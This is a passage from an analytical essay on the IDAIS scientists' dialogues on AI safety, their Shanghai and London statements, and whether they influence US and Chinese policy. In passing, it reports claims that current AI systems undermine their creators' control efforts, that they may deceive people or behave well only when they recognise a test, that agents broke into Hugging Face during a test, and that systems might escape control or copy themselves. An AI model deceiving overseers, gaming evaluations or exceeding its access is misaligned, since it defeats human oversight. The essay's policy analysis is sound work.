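The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Its main subjects were deception by AI systems, which had been one of five dangers raised in Beijing, and the possibility that these systems might escape human control.

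The signatories wrote that some existing AI systems showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The organisers say the statement includes several examples and case studies. Concordia AI considered this claim about existing systems the main difference from earlier statements, whose signatories had placed the risks largely in the future. Concordia is not a neutral observer, because its chief executive signed the Shanghai text, but the Beijing and Venice texts support its reading.

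Case studies are good evidence that a behaviour is possible, but they do not show how common it is in everyday use. They would also not prove that a system had crossed the Beijing red line on deception, which applies only to systems that can mislead people "consistently". The signatories still treated escape as a future danger, writing that advanced systems "may deceive humans and escape our control".

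The first of their three calls was for developers to provide safety assurance through rigorous evaluations, red teaming, and monitoring before and after release. This continued the Venice proposal.

They also called for global red lines that countries could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. These lines would be actions that an AI system must never take, whereas the Beijing list was mostly about abilities. Inspectors can more easily establish that a system has done something than that it is able to, particularly if it hides its abilities. But under a rule about behaviour, inspectors may detect a violation only after the system has caused harm.

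The remaining call was for research on systems that are "safe by design", meaning that engineers make them safe from the start instead of adding safeguards later. The concern about deception makes this more urgent, because good results in the evaluations from the first call prove little if a system can recognise a test and behave well only while being tested. The signatories asked for investment in research, which suggests that they did not think anyone could yet build an advanced system this way.

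The text became known as the Shanghai Consensus. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* described it as the first global call for governments and researchers to keep AI under human control, although the Ditchley signatories had warned of the same danger almost two years earlier. Yicai Global also reported that Andrew Yao, one of the hosts, thought Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance.

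After their technical discussions, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. The organisers again gave no names, and this time they did not describe how the officials reacted.

### The fifth meeting

The fifth dialogue, which the organisers had announced for early 2026, took place in London that April. The signatories shifted their focus from AI systems that deceive their makers to people who misuse AI. They mentioned loss of control only briefly, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead".

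In the London statement, which Tsinghua University published in Chinese and English, the signatories predicted that terrorists, criminals and others with very limited means would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. The Ditchley signatories had written about "the coming decades", but the London cyberattack forecast can be checked in April 2027.

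Their proposals were also more practical. Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability that triggered testing and a delay before release, and would put this in a "legal compact" instead of relying on promises. Developers would verify the identity of people using the most dangerous models and give trusted defenders early access so they could fix weaknesses first. To guard against biological attacks, the signatories proposed filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data and requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen orders.

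The London signatories did not mention red lines. They said frontier systems could already carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. This is close to the ability that the Beijing signatories had wanted to prohibit. The London group concentrated on testing, controlling access and limiting damage. The historical comparison also changed, from the Cold War to the Chernobyl disaster, which they said had "decimated the global nuclear industry". The Chernobyl comparison gives AI companies a commercial reason to care about safety, since a catastrophe could turn the public against their products.

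The signatories wrote in English that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" were at stake, but the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives (数千亿美元 and 数千万条生命). At least one version must be wrong, which suggests that nobody compared the final texts closely.

Tsinghua University describes three days of discussion and drafting in London but no session with officials or executives. The organisers either dropped that part of the usual programme or kept it private.

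## Do the dialogues work as a diplomatic channel?

IDAIS participants cannot sign a treaty or order a company to stop training a model. Any effect the dialogues have on policy comes from participants going home and persuading people who can do these things.

### How the talks are supposed to help

In theory, the dialogues build shared understanding and then trust between individuals, whose ideas reach governments and give officials language to use in their own talks. Suppose the United States and China want to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents but have never agreed on what counts as one. At a private meeting, scientists from both countries compare test results and work out which behaviour would alarm them all. Over meals and at later meetings, they get to know one another well enough to admit doubts, or to say that their own government would never accept a proposal. They then explain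 the idea to officials and executives at home. When the two governments open formal talks, their negotiators already have a definition that experts on both sides accept.

Guest and colleagues describe most of this process in their October 2023 handbook. They expected dialogues to improve decision-makers' understanding of AI safety and to serve as a "stepping stone" towards treaties and other official cooperation. One of the three authors, Fynn Heide, went on to run IDAIS, so the handbook is a good guide to what the organisers were trying to do, but it is weaker evidence that the approach works. The three drew on a few earlier science meetings, manuals on unofficial peace talks and their own knowledge of AI governance, and wrote that they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues.

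Their main advice was to make the meeting feel like joint research instead of a negotiation. Under the Chatham House rule, participants should be free to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it. Funders should have no strong link to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish policy. The handbook also borrows an example of good facilitation from Jones, an experienced organiser of Track II talks. Two groups were deadlocked because each thought its own side's politics were messy and the other side's were orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. Jones broke the deadlock by pointing this out.

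Guest and colleagues also favoured inviting people from other countries, so that the meeting would look less like a contest between the United States and China. This is hard to do evenly because, of the ten countries that publish the most AI research, they counted all but China and India as either the United States or its clear allies.

IDAIS departs from the handbook in two ways. Guest and colleagues treated a public statement as optional and expected much of the influence to come from participants' private conversations with their own institutions. IDAIS has produced a statement at every dialogue, and agreeing on a text within a few days is a kind of negotiation. Guest and colleagues also warned organisers to avoid anything that looked like unauthorised foreign policy, but the Beijing signatories' proposal to cut non-compliant countries off from global markets fits that description.

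The handbook warns of three harms. Participants who hear that AI could cause a catastrophe may conclude that their own side should build it first, a reaction the authors had seen repeatedly. Scientists who meet people from a rival country may lose influence at home. The talks may also spread technical knowledge that helps others build more powerful systems.

### The Pugwash comparison

Gardels likens IDAIS to the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear arms control. He credits Pugwash with helping to bring about the bans on biological and chemical weapons and three nuclear agreements: the partial test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Pugwash won a Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But Gardels was writing in *Noema*, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which had been a partner in the Venice dialogue. Guest and colleagues, citing the historian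 Paul Rubinson, name only two agreements that Pugwash contributed to, the test ban and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Even the claims on the shorter list are hard to prove. Governments negotiated both treaties, and they had other reasons to do so. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened leaders on both sides less than a year before they signed the test ban in 1963, and people in many countries were worried about radioactive fallout. Scientists may well have made agreement easier, but nobody can show that the treaties would have failed without them.

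Pugwash also had serious political problems. Some critics thought it too friendly to communism and others thought it too hostile. It lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom Americans saw as sympathetic to communism. President Johnson's administration avoided it for fear of political attacks, and visa problems kept some scientists from attending. Problems like these can prevent a dialogue from getting good ideas to governments.

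The first Pugwash conference took place six years before the test ban and fifteen years before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. IDAIS is three years old, so the lack of a treaty is not yet a sign of failure.

Scientists at Pugwash had to persuade the governments that owned the nuclear weapons, but an official who accepts an IDAIS proposal still has to impose it on private AI companies and find a way to verify that they comply. Those companies guard their methods from both domestic and foreign competitors, which limits what their staff can discuss.

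Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, doubts that the arms control precedent fits China's position. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, written shortly before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel argues that China's current nuclear build-up is the better parallel. China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and it may see proposals to restrain AI as a way to contain its rise.

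The handbook's other main historical case, the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, has a clearer result. Scientists met there to write safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad adopted their recommendations. But only 12 of the 139 participants came from countries that were not American allies. Also, many of the scientists depended on public grants, unlike large AI companies, so their funders could enforce the rules.

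### Have governments listened?

Chinese officials attended part of the Beijing dialogue. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* called their presence "a signal of tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". It is reasonable to see their presence as tacit endorsement of the forum, because senior officials would be unlikely to join such a meeting against their government's wishes. Extending that endorsement to the outcomes goes too far, since officials can listen to a proposal, and even praise it, without intending to adopt it.

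Zhang Ya-Qin made the strongest claim of influence. In the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, he said the statements had been "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in making policy and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know what Chinese officials read, but he is also one of the conveners, and he named no policy or regulation that would let outsiders check the claim.

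The careers of the Chinese participants are better evidence. China launched its AI safety body, CnAISDA, in February 2025. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) name Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan among the experts CnAISDA elevated. All three regularly sign IDAIS statements. Policy ideas in China often spread mainly through academics, and Xue advises the State Council, the country's cabinet. Singer and colleagues thought a speech by Xi Jinping suggested that the group might be influencing the leadership.

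IDAIS therefore reaches people with access to the Chinese government, but they had that access before they took part. Singer and colleagues cite the Bletchley summit and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction as examples of the international contacts that made AI safety a respectable subject in China. They also found that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and had not yet produced substantial safety rules at home.

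In the two weeks or so after the Beijing dialogue, two Chinese signatories, Xue and Zhang HongJiang, made public remarks that Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, described as probably their strongest yet in favour of safety measures. Zhang called for at least 10 or 15 per cent of AI research and development spending to go to safety, apparently the first time he had publicly asked for a minimum. The dialogue may have encouraged him to speak, though he asked for less than the third called for in a statement he had just signed.

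Several government decisions came soon after the dialogues, but none is good evidence that the dialogues influenced governments. The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024, two months after the Beijing dialogue, but Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to hold such talks. The talks led to an agreement later in 2024 on keeping nuclear weapons under human control, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Control of nuclear weapons is not among the five Beijing red lines.

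In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of its top leaders, called for a system to supervise AI safety. An expert interviewed by China Media Project said it was the first direct reference to AI safety, in the sense of public safety, in such a high-level document. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) confirmed that Beijing was giving safety a higher priority, but found its concerns still linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control in a new plan for technical standards. The Shanghai signatories had raised the same danger in July 2025, but so had many other researchers.

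Shared vocabulary does not settle the question either. Concordia AI clearly took up the IDAIS proposals, recommending the five Beijing red lines as inspiration for governments in AI Safety in China's *Concordia AI at the AI Seoul Summit*. But Concordia is a non-profit whose chief executive later signed the Shanghai statement. Other people use "red lines" to mean something different. Ji's *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’* reported that Chinese government advisers wanted red lines to protect jobs and data security.

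Evidence also suggests that the central concerns of IDAIS have had limited influence in China. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese regulators were still mainly concerned with information security and politically sensitive content. It expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress and considered cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical misuse more promising. The London signatories had moved towards those subjects three months earlier, so their statement has a better chance of being considered than the Shanghai one.

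### Objections

The statements are not binding. AI Safety in China made this point when Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance signed in Beijing, but still called their signatures notable because neither man had previously expressed major concern about frontier AI. A formal company pledge might not have achieved more. Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and a few other Chinese companies joined later. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of them had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. This is only a partial defence of IDAIS, because companies that don't keep their own promises have even less reason to act on an employee's signature.

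Another objection is that the organisers invite people who already agree. The handbook recommends something close to this, which is to choose participants who want to solve the problem and will be constructive. The best reply is that experts who agree on the danger still have to work out what to do about it, which takes time that officials rarely have.

People who attend meetings like IDAIS may be too hopeful about what governments will accept. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups generally thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.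 The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the result suggests that IDAIS should show its drafts to people who have negotiated with the Chinese government.

Chinese participants may not be free to disagree with their government. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but argues that the Communist Party's plans for AI seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists. Foreign participants therefore cannot be sure whether a scientist is giving a personal opinion or one the government permits. The permitted opinion is still useful to know, and people close to the government can carry messages back to it. Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences were also closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs.

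Chinese signatories have also endorsed specific demands, including a ban on systems that can copy themselves without human approval. They have more room to propose new rules than to criticise existing policy. A harder problem is that the two sides may use the same words to mean different things. Kimmel notes that "secure and controllable" can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's technology from foreigners. The handbook recommends shared glossaries for this reason, and the mismatched translations of the Ditchley and London statements show that IDAIS would benefit from one.

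The US government does not seem to take part in the dialogues. The organisers describe meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai but mention no serving US official, though some of the unnamed policymakers in Venice may have been American. AI Safety in China listed British government officials among the Beijing signatories, but the only two signatories from European institutions, Toby Ord and Robert Trager, worked at Oxford.

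American participants can brief their government privately, which is how influence is supposed to work, according to the handbook. The channel is still weaker if one government hears the proposals directly and the other hears them second-hand or not at all. Britain may be more receptive. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier*, Singer (2024) called AI safety one of the few openings for cooperation between Britain and China, and two of the five dialogues have taken place in England.

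Critics may also worry that the talks help China build better AI. Guest and colleagues thought the added risk was small, because researchers who want to share an idea can already publish it, and those who want to keep it secret would be especially careful in front of a rival. They suggested setting rules against sharing technical details and, in some cases, excluding people who work on the most advanced systems. Few such people from Western companies have signed IDAIS statements, which lowers the risk of a leak but also means the group knows less about the newest models.

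Finally, governments can use talks as a substitute for action. Kimmel writes that both countries may want to look responsible, or to delay binding rules, without conceding anything. This is a stronger objection to official negotiations than to IDAIS, because governments do not have to wait for a group of scientists before they regulate. But an official who praises a statement in private gets some credit for caring about safety without committing to anything, and the organisers make this easier by not naming the officials.

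### The other channels in 2026

IDAIS is no longer as unusual as it was. Tobin, reporting on the Venice dialogue for the *New York Times*, called the meetings "a rare venue" for Chinese and Western scientists. According to Kimmel, Concordia AI had counted twelve unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West by September 2026.

The two governments also resumed official contact in May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI after two years without one. On 20 September, days before Xi's visit to Washington, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage*, 2026). The American proposal, a system of incident alerts, left out export controls on chips, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert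 system to China*, 2026).

*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) said the two sides had agreed to hold a dialogue, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel. Both reports can be right, since the governments could agree to keep talking without signing anything specific about AI.

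In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The Venice signatories had proposed incident reporting and checks before release two years earlier. But a more immediate reason for an alert system had come in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Xiao (2026) cited that incident in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* as a reason for the two countries to communicate.

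There is one small visible link between the organisers and the debate around the summit. Kimmel took some of the survey topics from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a paper by SAIF's Saad Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for common ground between the two countries. Kimmel then used the survey to advise both governments on what to discuss. Ideas are supposed to reach governments this way, but these came from a research paper rather than an IDAIS statement.

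The United Nations offers much broader participation. It invited all 193 member states to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and a second session is due in New York in May 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations beforehand, governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A forum with those priorities is unlikely to spend much time on the exact wording of a red line.

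Yoshua Bengio is a convener of IDAIS and also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel's co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they feared this would politicise its evidence. At IDAIS, Bengio can recommend whatever the other signatories will accept. By contrast, Singapore's scientific exchange, which produced the 2025 consensus on research priorities, lets company scientists join without taking a position on regulation.

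IDAIS can still add continuity. During the two years without official talks, its participants met in Venice, Shanghai and London. China has suspended official dialogues over unrelated disputes, as it did after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and could do so again. Politics also affects private meetings. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet than before, and that some fear taking part could make future travel harder. Xiao says IDAIS is among the groups already discussing many of the technical questions, and considers the main obstacles political.

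Some technical work remains that governments are poorly equipped to do. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that no single US institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, and that China has a parallel problem. In mid-November it was still unclear what would trigger an alert between the two countries, who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Only the governments can decide who staffs the channel, but scientists could help work out what should trigger an alert, a question the Venice signatories had begun to consider when they proposed tripwires.
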